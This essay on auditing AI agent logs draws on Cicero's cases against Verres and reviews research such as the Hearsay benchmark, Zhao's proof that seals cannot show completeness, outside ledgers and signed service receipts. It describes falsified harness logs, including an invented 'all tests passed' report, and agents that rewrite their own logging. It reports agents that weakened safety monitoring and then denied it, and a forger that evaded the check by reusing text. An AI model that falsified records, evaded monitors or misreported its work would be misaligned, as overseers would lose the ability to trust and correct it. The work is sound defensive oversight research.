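About ten years before he governed Sicily, Verres was quaestor to the consul Gnaeus Carbo, who was fighting a civil war against Sulla. Verres deserted to Sulla and filed accounts for Carbo's money with the treasury's quaestors in Rome. Cicero quotes them in *In C. Verrem* (Cicero, 1903 translation), in a speech he wrote for the second hearing:

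| Entry | Sesterces |
|---|---|
| Received | 2,235,417 |
| Spent on soldiers' pay, grain, deputies, the acting quaestor and the commander's staff | 1,635,417 |
| Left at Ariminum | 600,000 |

The figures balance exactly (2,235,417 − 1,635,417 = 600,000), but this proves very little when one man chooses all three. If Verres had spent only 1,335,417 sesterces and kept 300,000 for himself, he could have written 1,635,417 and the accounts would still have balanced.

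The remainder is suspiciously round. If every remainder were equally likely, real spending would leave an exact multiple of 100,000 only about one time in 100,000. There could be an innocent reason, such as a quaestor depositing a round sum and paying the odd coins to the soldiers. The figure is a reason to question Verres, but it doesn't show that he stole anything.

Cicero complained mainly about how short the accounts were. He asked whether he, Verres's advocate Hortensius, or anyone else had ever submitted accounts like these. As prosecutor, Cicero had every reason to exaggerate, but the brevity did make the accounts hard to challenge. They gave a single total for five kinds of spending, which left him nobody to question. If Verres had listed 40,000 sesterces paid to a particular grain dealer, Cicero could have questioned the dealer.

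Verres's account of the 600,000 sesterces was easier to attack because he had at least said where they were. Cicero claimed that the money never reached Carbo, Sulla or the treasury. He said Verres chose Ariminum (now Rimini) because the town had fallen and soldiers had plundered it by the time he filed, so missing money would surprise nobody. Cicero added that many townspeople had survived and could testify. Verres went into exile before the second hearing, so no court tested Cicero's claims.

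Caesar's later rule on copies would only have given Cicero the same three figures in three places.

### Obeying only the rule on filing

Lucius Calpurnius Piso, Caesar's father-in-law, governed Macedonia after Caesar's law had come into force. In *In Pisonem* (Cicero, 1931 translation), a speech of 55 BC, Cicero imagines Piso boasting to Caesar that he promptly gave the treasury his accounts, as the law required, and obeyed the law in nothing else. In the speech, the clerk who copied out the accounts murmurs a line from a comedy by Plautus, "The count indeed is plain, the coin - is gone!"

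The speech is invective against Piso, who was consul in 58 BC when Cicero went into exile, and whom Cicero blamed for it. Cicero never prosecuted him. He said he did not want to burden Caesar, but his translator quotes an earlier editor who thought he did not dare. We therefore cannot tell from the speech whether any money was missing. But Cicero evidently expected his audience to understand how a governor could steal and still file impeccable accounts.

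The joke is also some evidence that the rule on accounts belonged to Caesar's extortion law, since it works best if one statute contained both that rule and the rules Piso had supposedly broken. Later in the speech Cicero lists several of those offences, including unlawful demands for grain, and says that the Julian law forbids them all.

Cicero also accuses Piso of disguising money he had no right to. Provincials sometimes gave a departing governor gold for a crown, which Caesar's law allowed him to accept only if the senate had decreed him a triumph. According to Cicero, Piso could not bear to give up money he already had and "merely changed the names and descriptions of the various sums". If he did this in his accounts, every amount could have been correct and the total would still have balanced, so only someone who knew where the gold came from could have detected the false descriptions.

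### Four kinds of write access

Write access is the ability to add to a record or change what it contains. It comes in four kinds, and the kind a supervised party has determines how badly it can mislead the record's readers.

An agent with the least access to the log only supplies the content of entries that something else writes. The payment-chasing agent might report that it has checked each invoice against the customer's name, and the harness stores that sentence word for word. The entry accurately records what the agent wrote, but the agent may not have checked any invoices.

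A party that can add entries to a record can invent events, and some agents have a tool for writing notes to a log. If the log has no other source, such an agent can also omit events by not writing them down.

The third kind of access is the power to change or delete stored entries, which Cato used when he erased the remission of a debt at the treasury. The last kind is control of the logging software or its keys, like that of a governor who instructs the scribe and wears the signet ring. A party with this control decides what goes into the record and can seal it validly.

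In the table below, a "seal" is a hash chain without an outside checkpoint. "Outside copies" are full copies that other people have already received. The "outside custodian" holds only regular checkpoints and a record of when each arrived.

| Write access | What a seal catches | What outside copies catch | What an outside custodian catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying content | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
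| Adding entries | Nothing | Entries backdated to before the last copy | Entries backdated to before the last checkpoint |
| Changing or deleting stored entries | Careless changes, and careful ones if the seal needs a key the editor lacks | Any change to the copied entries, with the original text | Any change to entries under a checkpoint, without the original text |
| Controlling the software or keys | Nothing reliably | Later changes to the copied entries | Later changes to entries under a checkpoint, and missing checkpoints |

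None of the safeguards detects a statement that was false when the supervised party first made it, and this kind of falsification requires the least access. They also miss events that were never logged.

Log designers usually concentrate on the third kind of access. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier paper from Zhao's group, grades logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. It found that only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. The scale is useful for stored entries, but a firm could invent every line of a log, sign it and still reach the top level.

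Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals, because the recorder cannot guarantee that every event reaches it. *HANSARD* (2026), which proposes an architecture for investigating what agents did, goes further and calls "securing storage, while trusting capture" the wrong threat model.

### What sixteen agent frameworks keep

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider can learn from the record a harness writes. They named their benchmark after what they describe as the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct.

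They first examined the source code of sixteen frameworks for building or running agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None did. Thirteen kept nothing similar, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. One of those three added a checksum, a fingerprint that the framework also calculated.

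Fourteen of the sixteen received the lowest rating on a finer scale for the record of each session. They either kept no lasting record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation.

A language model judged each framework three times and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. A model from another company repeated the work and also found no record that an outsider could check, though it gave one more framework partial credit. People re-judged only a sample of verdicts on other features and agreed with the model on 26 of 33, just short of the 80% threshold that Dai and colleagues had set in advance. So nobody has confirmed the main result by hand, although two models searching separately are unlikely to have missed a prominent feature sixteen times.

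The sixteen frameworks are mostly tools for writing software, and the study left out closed-source products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. An operator can add a separate recorder to any of the sixteen. The finding applies to a firm that installs one of these frameworks and relies on its built-in record.

### A harness made to lie

For the next test, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a harness for programming agents, and then inserted a small piece of code that made the harness falsify its own record. In fourteen runs, the altered harness omitted the model's first reply. In another fourteen, it added a paragraph the model had never written, stating that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed.

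The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs. This was predictable, because a hash chain fingerprints whatever the harness writes. Dai and colleagues also kept a second record outside the harness, which exposed all 28 falsehoods.

The test used an altered harness but an unmodified model. Claude Sonnet 5 did the programming, sent its replies as usual and had no part in the deception. The test therefore provides no evidence that models falsify logs. Its result applies to anyone who controls the code that writes the log, such as a dishonest operator, an intruder or an agent with permission to edit that code.

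### A harness that loses calls by accident

The outside record also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection, so its record looks complete even though that exchange is missing.

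Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%) were missing. The harness had rejected 21 because they came in groups and 14 because they contained an argument it did not accept. The other two remain unexplained.

The refused calls presumably had no effect, because the harness never carried them out, but they can still matter a great deal to an investigator. An agent that tried to delete a folder has shown that it was willing to, and a supervisor would want to know that before giving it wider permissions.

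The number of misleading records depended heavily on the model. SWE-agent produced 4 in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. These figures use a slightly stricter count than the one that gives 19. An operator who had tested the harness with one model could easily have missed a fault that became common after switching to another.

Of 365 unaltered records from the study's five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A reader with only the record could not tell whether it was one of the 33.

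### Whether a careful reader can tell

Even if a seal cannot show that an entry is true, an experienced reader might notice that something is wrong, as Cicero did with Verres's accounts. Dai and colleagues tested this on 115 records of programming tasks. In a copy of each, they removed an entry, changed one or added one describing something that never happened.

To make the forgeries hard to detect, the researchers showed a version of Claude each altered copy beside its original and repaired the obvious traces. After five rounds, Claude picked the altered copy 57.5% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Three models and twenty volunteers then read the copies one at a time, without the originals. Three volunteers judged each copy, and the majority decided.

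The last two columns apply the measured rates to a more realistic case, in which 10 records in 1,000 have been altered.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Untouched originals flagged | Of 10 altered records, flagged | Of 990 untouched records, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 5 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 5 | 198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 9 | 413 |
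| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 4 | 95 |

Claude was the best of the four models at telling altered records from unaltered ones, but an investigator using it would still open about 57 cases to find five of the ten real alterations. Gemini found more, mainly because it flagged almost everything. About ten percentage points of its false-alarm rate came from placeholders that replaced repeated text in long records.

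Removed entries were especially hard to notice. DeepSeek flagged 22% of records with a removed entry, barely more than the 20% of untouched records it flagged. It flagged 80% of records with an invented entry. An invented entry can contradict the text around it, but a careful deletion may leave no contradiction to detect.

Claude and DeepSeek also read the records from the altered aider. When asked directly whether the record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. When asked this question, Claude suspected the invented paragraph in all fourteen records. When asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

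Records are still useful for finding out what went wrong. With them, the three models correctly named the fault the agent was dealing with in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the finished code. But they overrated their evidence. Gemini, for example, classed 96% of the passages it cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, when only 41% did.

These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and the volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers. Claude's results may also have suffered because the forgeries had been adjusted against a model from the same family, although Claude did no worse on the forgeries that model had failed to spot. Newer models may well read records better, but they cannot recover an event from a record that contains no trace of it.

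### Agents that can edit their harness

An ordinary agent supplies content for the log and has no legitimate reason to change it, but it may be able to. The altered test harness, aider, keeps its chat history as a plain file in the same folder as the code it works on, so an agent that can edit any file there could also edit its own history.

Some research agents now rewrite their harness, the code that runs them, to improve their performance. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that can change all of this code, including its instructions, its tools and the control of each step. A fixed interface beneath the harness calls the model, carries out commands and records the entire run, so the agent's actions are still recorded outside the code it rewrites, whatever changes it makes.

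*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), by contrast, lets the model rewrite tools, memory, execution policies and hooks, which are pieces of code that run automatically at set points. Only the interface that feeds tasks into the harness has to stay the same. Developers often use hooks for logging, and a log that depended on one would be open to rewriting.

An agent can come to log less without any intent to hide something. Suppose the payment-chasing firm lets its agent speed up the harness and judges each new version by how many invoices get paid per hour. Writing log entries takes time and collects no money, so a version that writes fewer scores slightly better. Its chain would still verify, as aider's did. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the company's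 internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating any change to a harness like a code change to a safety-critical system, with tests on unseen tasks and a way to roll back. For logs, the tests should include planted events that the new version has to record, since a harness can perform well on every task while recording only half of the events. The operator should also keep the recorder and its keys in a location the agent cannot write to.

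If an agent gains control of the logging code, only the entries covered by earlier checkpoints stay protected, as after a break-in. A version number in the log is weak evidence of which code was running, because a rewritten harness can still print the old number.

### Why a seal cannot prove completeness

Zhao proves that, under stated assumptions, no arrangement of hashes can reveal what a writer left out, which these cases alone do not establish.

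The proof concerns claims that every action of some kind followed a policy. One example is the claim that a manager approved every email the payment-chasing agent sent in March. An auditor can return one of three verdicts. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records cover every email and that the manager approved each one. It is *contradicted* if the records show that the agent sent an email without approval. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor should name the missing record.

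Zhao assumes that the supervised party writes its own log and may sign it. The party can leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take. There may also be independent writers, such as a mail gateway (the server that all outgoing email passes through) run by another team. They accurately record what reaches them, and the supervised party cannot alter or forge their records.

A *world* is a possible history of the period, with its records, that fits these assumptions. A method of reaching verdicts is *sound* if it never produces the verdict "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

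The first step is a lemma, a small result that the main proof uses. If two worlds give the auditor the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound method must answer "undecidable" in both. The toy hash chain from earlier, in which invoices 12 and 40 gave the fingerprint 76, provides an example:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices the agent emailed | 12, 40 | 12, 40, 25 |
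| Emails a manager approved | 12, 40 | 12, 40 |
| Invoices in the log | 12, 40 | 12, 40 |
| Checkpoint the custodian holds | 76 | 76 |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

The auditor sees the same log, approvals and checkpoint in both worlds, so any fixed method gives the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".

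If the harness had recorded the third email and the firm had deleted it later, the custodian would have held the fingerprint 53 instead of 76, which would have revealed the deletion. In World 2, the email never entered the chain, so no fingerprint depended on it.

The main result extends this to every case in which an unapproved email could leave no independent trace. For any world where the claim is true, there is a second world that differs only by one unapproved email, which the supervised party omits from its log and no independent writer records. The claim is false in the second world, but the auditor's records are the same in both, so by the lemma the verdict in the first must be "undecidable". A sound method also cannot return "supported" where the claim is false, so it can never return "supported".

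Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not change this, and more copies or a more honest custodian would not either. They all depend on the entries that the supervised party submits, and those entries are the same with or without the hidden email.

Numbering the entries does not get round the proof, because a firm that leaves an email out can give its number to the next one. A missing number does reveal a missing entry when somebody else assigns the numbers, as in *HANSARD*, where witnesses outside the agent number each event on the channels they watch. The witnesses are independent writers, so the condition for the proof no longer holds on those channels.

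### What an auditor can still conclude

Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an agent emails a document to a press address, and its own log contains a confirmation under an employee's account. The firm's policy requires a separate permission from an authorisation server, whose complete log contains none for this email. The email therefore contradicts the claim that all the month's emails had permission, even if half the other records are missing. If the server's log for that hour had been lost, it would be impossible to decide whether the email had permission, because the permission might have been in the lost part.

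The same invented firm's chained and signed log, discussed earlier, passed every check. But it lists three emails, and the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor knows the mismatch needs explaining but cannot yet blame the agent.

The assumption that the supervised party never invents an action is doubtful, since the altered aider invented a round of testing. The impossibility result holds without it. If the supervised party can also invent entries, its log is compatible with even more histories, which makes the claim harder to support. The assumption matters more when the party's own log is used to contradict a claim, because without it an entry describing a violation might be false. A faulty program might write such an entry, though people seldom invent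 evidence against themselves.

A sound method in Zhao's sense must also be right in every possible world. Few auditors work to that standard, and they more often ask how likely a claim is to be true. A log can help answer that question even if the supervised party wrote it, so *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) is too sweeping when it calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence".

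Suppose that, before anyone checks the log, there is a 10% chance that the agent sent an unapproved email in March. The log contains no such email. If *m* is the probability that the harness would have failed to record one, the chance that the agent sent one is now 0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9). If the harness loses 9% of events at random, the share of calls that SWE-agent lost with GPT-5.5, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would miss such an email half the time, the chance is still about 5%.

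For a firm that would certainly have hidden the email, *m* is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. Sealing the log does not lower *m*, because *m* depends on what happens before the seal. To estimate *m*, an auditor must know how often the harness misses events, which he can only check against events he learned about from another source.

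## Records made by someone else

To find out what a log omits, an auditor needs a second writer, a party outside the supervised party's control that makes its own record of the same events. A custodian, as Laodicea was for Cicero's accounts, only keeps what the supervised party hands over. A banker who entered Cicero's payments in his own books would have been a second writer.

The auditor compares the two records in both directions. Suppose the payment-chasing firm's mail provider keeps its own list of the invoices the agent emailed:

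| Provider's list | Agent's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | The records agree |
| 40 | 40 | The records agree |
| 25 | 24 | Someone changed the log entry |
| 31 | None | The log omits an email |
| None | 60 | Someone invented the log entry, or the email never reached the provider |

An email that only the provider recorded was omitted from the log, while an entry found only in the log was invented, unless the email got lost on the way. A changed entry produces both mismatches. For example, if a 25 was changed to a 24 in the log, the 25 appears only in the provider's records and the 24 only in the log. Comparing the two records can't reveal an email that is missing from both.

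Zhao notes that financial auditors test whether a company's books are complete by starting from independent sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and tracing each item into the books.

### Verres and Dolabella

Around 80 BC, some years before he governed Sicily, Verres served in Cilicia under its governor, Gnaeus Dolabella. When Dolabella's quaestor was killed, Verres took over the quaestor's duties, so he and Dolabella each had to account for the transactions between them. Marcus Scaurus later prosecuted Dolabella for extortion and won, with Verres testifying for the prosecution.

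Cicero quotes three differences between the two men's accounts from the schedule of damages against Dolabella:

| Item | Verres's figure, compared with Dolabella's | Difference in sesterces |
|---|---|---|
| Money Verres paid to Dolabella | Higher | 435,000 |
| Money Dolabella paid to Verres | Lower | 232,000 |
| Corn Verres received | Lower | 1,800,000 |

The differences add up to 2,467,000 sesterces. (Another English translation has 535,000 for the first, which would raise the total to 2,567,000.)

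All three differences favour Verres, since by his own figures he had paid out more and received less. But Dolabella's figures favour Dolabella in the same way. The comparison therefore proves that at least one man's accounts were wrong, but not whose. An early commentator, quoted in a note to the translation, makes the same point and adds that Dolabella was a convicted extortioner. It means little that all the differences run the same way, because the schedule set out what Dolabella owed and is unlikely to have listed differences that reduced his debt.

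Cicero was certain that Verres was the one lying. In *In Verrem 2.3* (Cicero, 1928 translation), he claims that Verres embezzled the money and escaped blame because Dolabella's conviction covered the loss. He complains that Verres delayed filing his accounts until Dolabella was in exile and could not dispute them. Verres's excuse was that the prosecutors had sealed his account books, and Cicero replies that Verres could have copied them.

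When two interested parties disagree, a third person's record can help, especially if that person had less at stake. Cicero found that Verres had a long account with Quintus and Gnaeus Postumus Curtius, and that none of its items appeared in Verres's own books.

Cicero used the accounts of the cities in Sicily. The treasury had given Verres money to buy corn, but he rejected Halaesa's corn and made the city pay him cash instead. Verres might have claimed that independent merchants had handled the whole business, but the city's accounts named a friend of his, his freedman and his clerk as the men who took the money. Cicero praised these accounts for containing no insertions or sudden additions. Eleven years later, defending Flaccus, he told the judges that Greek cities entered whatever suited them. He was arguing a case both times, so neither remark settles how reliable such accounts were.

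### The tax company's letters

One company collected both the pasture rents of Sicily and the 5% duty on exports from Syracuse. It lost money whenever goods left the harbour untaxed, so it had its own reason to keep track of them. Lucius Canuleius, its agent at the harbour, sent it detailed lists of goods that Verres had exported without paying the duty. Lucius Carpinatius, who managed the pasture rents, also wrote to complain about Verres.

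According to *In Verrem 2.2* (Cicero, 1928 translation), Carpinatius then became Verres's friend and partner. He followed Verres from town to town and lent money at interest to people who wanted to buy favours from Verres. He also began writing to the company about how much Verres was doing for it, hoping, Cicero says, to undo the effect of his earlier letters. When Verres was about to leave Sicily, Carpinatius urged the shareholders to turn out and thank him, which they did because they thought it would benefit them.

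Verres asked a friend, then the company's chairman, to make sure its records contained nothing that could hurt him. The chairman waited until most of the shareholders had gone, then called the directors together. They resolved to remove every record that damaged Verres's reputation.

Cicero knew from handling many cases about tax contractors that directors liked to keep copies of the company's records when they passed them on to their successors. He worked out who had held the records while Verres was in Sicily and visited one of them, Lucius Vibius, without warning. There he found two papers from Canuleius, which he sealed at once. They covered a few months and listed 400 casks of honey, 50 dining couches, a lot of Maltese cloth and some chandeliers, all exported for Verres free of duty.

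Canuleius put the company's loss at 60,000 sesterces. At 5%, that implies goods worth 1,200,000 sesterces. (The 1928 translation prints 1,900,000, but 5% of that would be 95,000.) Cicero invited the judges to imagine the total over three years and from every port. That inference was weak, because he had looked for the director of the year that most needed investigating, and the surviving months may have been unusually bad.

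Cicero also inspected the books that Carpinatius kept at Syracuse, which the company could not decently suppress. They recorded loans to people who had paid Verres to get out of trouble, made in the same months as those payments. He noticed that a number of entries recorded money received from a "Gaius Verrutius". The first four letters, *Verr*, were untouched, but someone had written the rest of the name over an erasure. Verrutius had no dealings with Carpinatius before Verres arrived or after he left. When Cicero asked who Verrutius was, Carpinatius hesitated and went red. Cicero took the original name to be Verres.

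The law barred anyone from taking tax contractors' accounts to Rome, so Cicero brought Carpinatius before the new governor, Metellus, and the crowd shouted that nobody called Verrutius had ever lived in Sicily. Cicero copied the accounts in the marketplace, including the erasures, with help from leading local men. Others checked the copy against the original and sealed it.

Cicero is our only source for most of this, and he published the speech after Verres had fled. In it he offered to call the directors to testify about their resolution, but by then nobody could hold him to the offer. If the story is broadly true, Canuleius's lists were dangerous to Verres because Verres had not written them and had no power over the man who had.

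Carpinatius, though, also began as an independent critic, and within three years he was apparently helping to hide payments. His early complaints were good evidence against Verres, but his later praise was very weak evidence for him. An outside writer can lose his independence, so it matters when he wrote as well as who he was.

While Verres was serving under Dolabella, he sold a warship that belonged to Miletus, a city on the coast of Asia. According to Cicero, the Milesians obeyed an order to keep the sale out of their public records, but as soon as the man who gave the order had left, they recorded the sale and the reason for the delay.

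### An outside ledger for agents

To do its job, a harness must call the model and act on the computer it runs on. Dai and colleagues put a recorder at both points. One is a proxy, a program that relays every message between the harness and the model and keeps a copy. The other records each program that starts, each file that changes and each program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. Both write to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness. This outside record exposed the altered harness and SWE-agent's lost tool calls.

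They use a program to compare the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. For each log format, a rule of 15 to 26 lines splits the log into pieces, such as one reply or one command, and the program looks for each piece in the ledger. Each format may also need a short list of exemptions for text that can be missing from the ledger for innocent reasons, such as an error message that the harness wrote itself.

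Researchers can easily make their own method look better than it is by writing an exemption for each false alarm they have already seen. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the agents ran. In all the tests, they altered copies of real logs in the same ways as they had for the human and model readers.

| Test | Altered logs found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
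|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed first, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The same rules, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| Earlier runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all of them |

The single false alarm in the last row makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those logs, so 37 is the fairer figure. Most of the 37 came from a harmless gap in the proxy's records, which lack the output of a run's last command because it is never sent back to the model.

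The right-hand column counts only text that appeared to be invented or changed. The check for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs. All 15 came from SWE-agent and really were missing tool calls. The rules were strict enough to flag all 199 unaltered logs that Dai and colleagues compared with the ledger of a different task.

This is far better than any reader did with the log alone. Claude, the best of them, found about half of the alterations. Giving readers the ledger as well hardly helped them name the fault. On the first set of runs, the share they got right changed by at most two percentage points. The researchers did not ask readers to look for alterations using the ledger, so the good results come from the mechanical comparison.

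Dai and colleagues also tested the check against an informed forger. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add one invented passage to each of 100 logs without the check detecting it. The check caught all 65 passages that used new wording but missed the other 35, which repeated text that had appeared in the run. It missed them because it tested only whether a passage was in the ledger, not how many times. This gap is serious because a true "all tests passed" can become false when copied to a later point in the run. A stricter version that counts repetitions, corrected after the first 50 attempts, caught all of the second 50, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

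A copy of the model's messages doesn't help if the harness also falsifies what the model receives. In 14 runs, the researchers set a harness to replace the output of any failed test with a pass before it reached the model or the log. The test failed in 11 of those runs. The proxy recorded the same false result as the log, but the exit code revealed the substitution in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

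The ledger still belongs to the operator, who could rewrite it, but the operator cannot change the copies of the calls that the model provider keeps. For the 84 runs in the strictest test, the provider returned copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses tested later, it returned only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316, or about 73% overall. Those copies also matched, but an auditor could not have checked the remaining calls against the provider's records.

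Running the ledger takes few resources. It needs about 1.08 times the storage of the logs it checks, although the researchers' own version took 2.78 times because it saved many near-duplicates. The proxy delayed each call by about a millisecond.

The strictest test missed two alterations. One changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the output of a run's last command, which never passes through the proxy, and the other recorder keeps only the exit code. The tests also covered only short programming tasks in a setting the researchers controlled. A ledger of messages can prove that an agent wrote "I checked every invoice" without showing whether it checked any.

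### Receipts from the services an agent calls

For that, an auditor needs someone who saw the action itself. A mail provider knows whether it sent an email, and a bank knows whether it made a payment. That is why Figuera has the called services sign the receipts in his scheme, Sello, which works as follows:

1. The agent carries an authorisation token, a signed digital pass that contains its owner's public encryption key.
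2. When the agent calls a service, the service checks the signature on the token. If the agent or its operator had swapped in a different key, the signature would no longer fit.
3. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
4. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, so that only the owner can read it.
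6. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own key and publishes it in a public log.
7. Later, the owner searches the log for receipts that carry the hash of the token, checks the log's proof and the service's signature, and decrypts them.

The agent and its operator never hold the service's signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt even if they control every line of the agent's own log. Once the service has reported a key stolen, they cannot use it to backdate a receipt either, because Figuera dates a receipt by when the public log received it and ignores the time written inside.

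The owner can compare the receipts with the agent's log. A receipt without a log entry suggests that the log omits a call. If a log entry has no receipt, the agent may have invented the call, the service may have failed to issue a receipt, or the public log may not have returned it.

The hashes limit what the owner can learn about a request missing from the log. If the payment-chasing agent's log includes an email, the owner can hash the request and check it against the receipt. If the log leaves the email out, the receipt still shows that the agent sent something at 14:02, so the owner would know to ask about it. But the receipt doesn't show which invoice the email concerned or who it was sent to, unless the service has chosen to add those details.

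The owner can check a receipt in about 0.28 milliseconds, less time than the service needs to produce one. An agent that took 50 actions a minute would collect 72,000 receipts a day, which the owner's computer could check in about 23 seconds. Figuera measured this on a laptop with a stand-in for the public log, so the figures leave out the time it takes to send receipts over the internet. A service could send them after answering the agent.

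If an agent deletes a folder on its own machine, no outside service is involved, so there is no receipt. Figuera accepts that an owner who finds no receipts cannot tell an idle agent from one that is busy elsewhere. He suggests that chosen services could send receipts at fixed intervals even when nothing happens, so that a missing receipt would be suspicious, but an operator might block those as well. Receipts also would not have revealed the calls that SWE-agent lost, because the harness rejected them before they reached any tool.

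A service can also conspire with the operator and sign a false receipt, or sign an old event again as if it had happened twice. Figuera relies on receipts from several services, since a real purchase would leave receipts from both the shop and the bank, while a false one might have only the shop's. This assumes that at least one service is honest. A service that depends on the operator's business has the same reason to cooperate with the operator as the tax company had. Even honest receipts are no use to an owner if whoever runs the public log withholds them. Using several logs reduces this problem.

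The most immediate difficulty is that nobody issues these receipts. Adoption was zero when Figuera published the proposal in May 2026, and he admits that services had no reason to start issuing them. He hopes that regulators will require receipts, that payment systems will settle only transactions that have them, or that customers will pay more for services that issue them.

The Sicilian case suggests that payment is the most promising of these. Canuleius listed Verres's cargoes because the company was owed duty on them, not because anyone had asked him to supervise a governor. Many services already keep records of deliveries and charges for a similar reason. An auditor can ask for those records today, though they are unsigned and the service may refuse.

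### The March emails

Zhao uses an invented firm to show how an auditor can combine records from several writers. The firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao ran no agent, so the example illustrates the method but does not show how well it works in practice.

The statement is too vague to check because it covers no particular period and leaves "approval" undefined. Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each one was sent, a signed-in person must have approved a permission specifying the recipient and the attachment's hash. One permission may cover a batch of documents for one recipient, so nobody has to approve each email separately.

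Three systems record the relevant evidence. The agent keeps its own log. An authorisation server, run by the firm's identity team, records permissions. A mail gateway, run by the IT department, records each delivery and calculates the attachment's hash itself.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 4 March | Sent, with a permission number | A person approved it three seconds earlier, for the same recipient and attachment | Delivered a second later, and the recipient and hash match | Met the policy |
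| Second, 6 March | Sent to a press address after a confirmation in the chat window | Complete log, no permission | Delivered, and the hash matches | Broke the policy |
| Third | Sent, with no permission number | Log for that hour lost | Delivered | Undecidable |
| Fourth | No entry | No matching permission | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

No single record would have been enough even for the first email, because the server can show only that a person approved something and the gateway can show only that something was delivered. The two records have to match on the recipient and the attachment. Otherwise an agent could get permission to send a harmless summary and then send a confidential contract instead.

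The second email alone contradicts the claim, and the confirmation in the chat window doesn't change that. The agent's own software recorded the click, so an outsider can't tell from the record what the person saw, or whether a person clicked at all. But the finding concerns only the firm's policy, and the employee may well have wanted the email to go out.

A storage migration destroyed the server's log for the hour of the third email. The auditor should report that loss as a separate failure, without treating it as proof that the email broke the policy.

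Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message, to settle who sent emails like the fourth. He also suggests that the gateway check for permission before it delivers anything, which could have stopped the second email instead of only exposing it.

Even if the second email had never existed, the claim would have lacked support until the auditor had matched every delivery in March to a permission and was confident that all of them had passed through the gateway.

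### When a second writer is enough

A second record-keeper can show that a log is complete only if every relevant action has to go through them. Canuleius saw what left Syracuse, but Sicily had many harbours, and Cicero says that Verres used Messana for anything he wanted to send out secretly. The lists from Syracuse could therefore prove that Verres had avoided duty there, but an empty list would not have shown whether he had shipped goods from other harbours.

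The March gateway has the same weakness if the agent can also open a webmail page in a browser. Dai and colleagues closed off such routes in their strictest test by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No connection bypassed the proxy in any of the 84 runs. An agent that has to browse the web and use many services is harder to confine, and every exit must be logged.

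Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that the agent sent an unapproved email in March, and that the firm would certainly have kept it out of the log. If the gateway would have recorded 95% of such emails and has no record of one, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6%. But this holds only if the gateway would have recorded 95% of the emails somebody wanted to hide. It may record 95% of all the firm's mail and none of those, if the sender knows a route that bypasses the gateway, and then the chance is still 10%.

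The supervised party must also be unable to write to the second record. In Dai and colleagues' first experiments, the two recorders shared one database login, which the harness could access. A dishonest harness could have added rows that appeared to come from the independent recorder. None of the five harnesses did. For the later runs, the researchers gave each recorder its own login and blocked the harness from using the independent recorder's.

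Whether a record-keeper is outside the supervised party's control depends on whom the auditor suspects. The IT department's gateway log is a good check on a faulty agent or the team that runs it. But a customer who distrusts the whole firm would need a record from his own mail provider or from the recipient, because the firm also controls the gateway.

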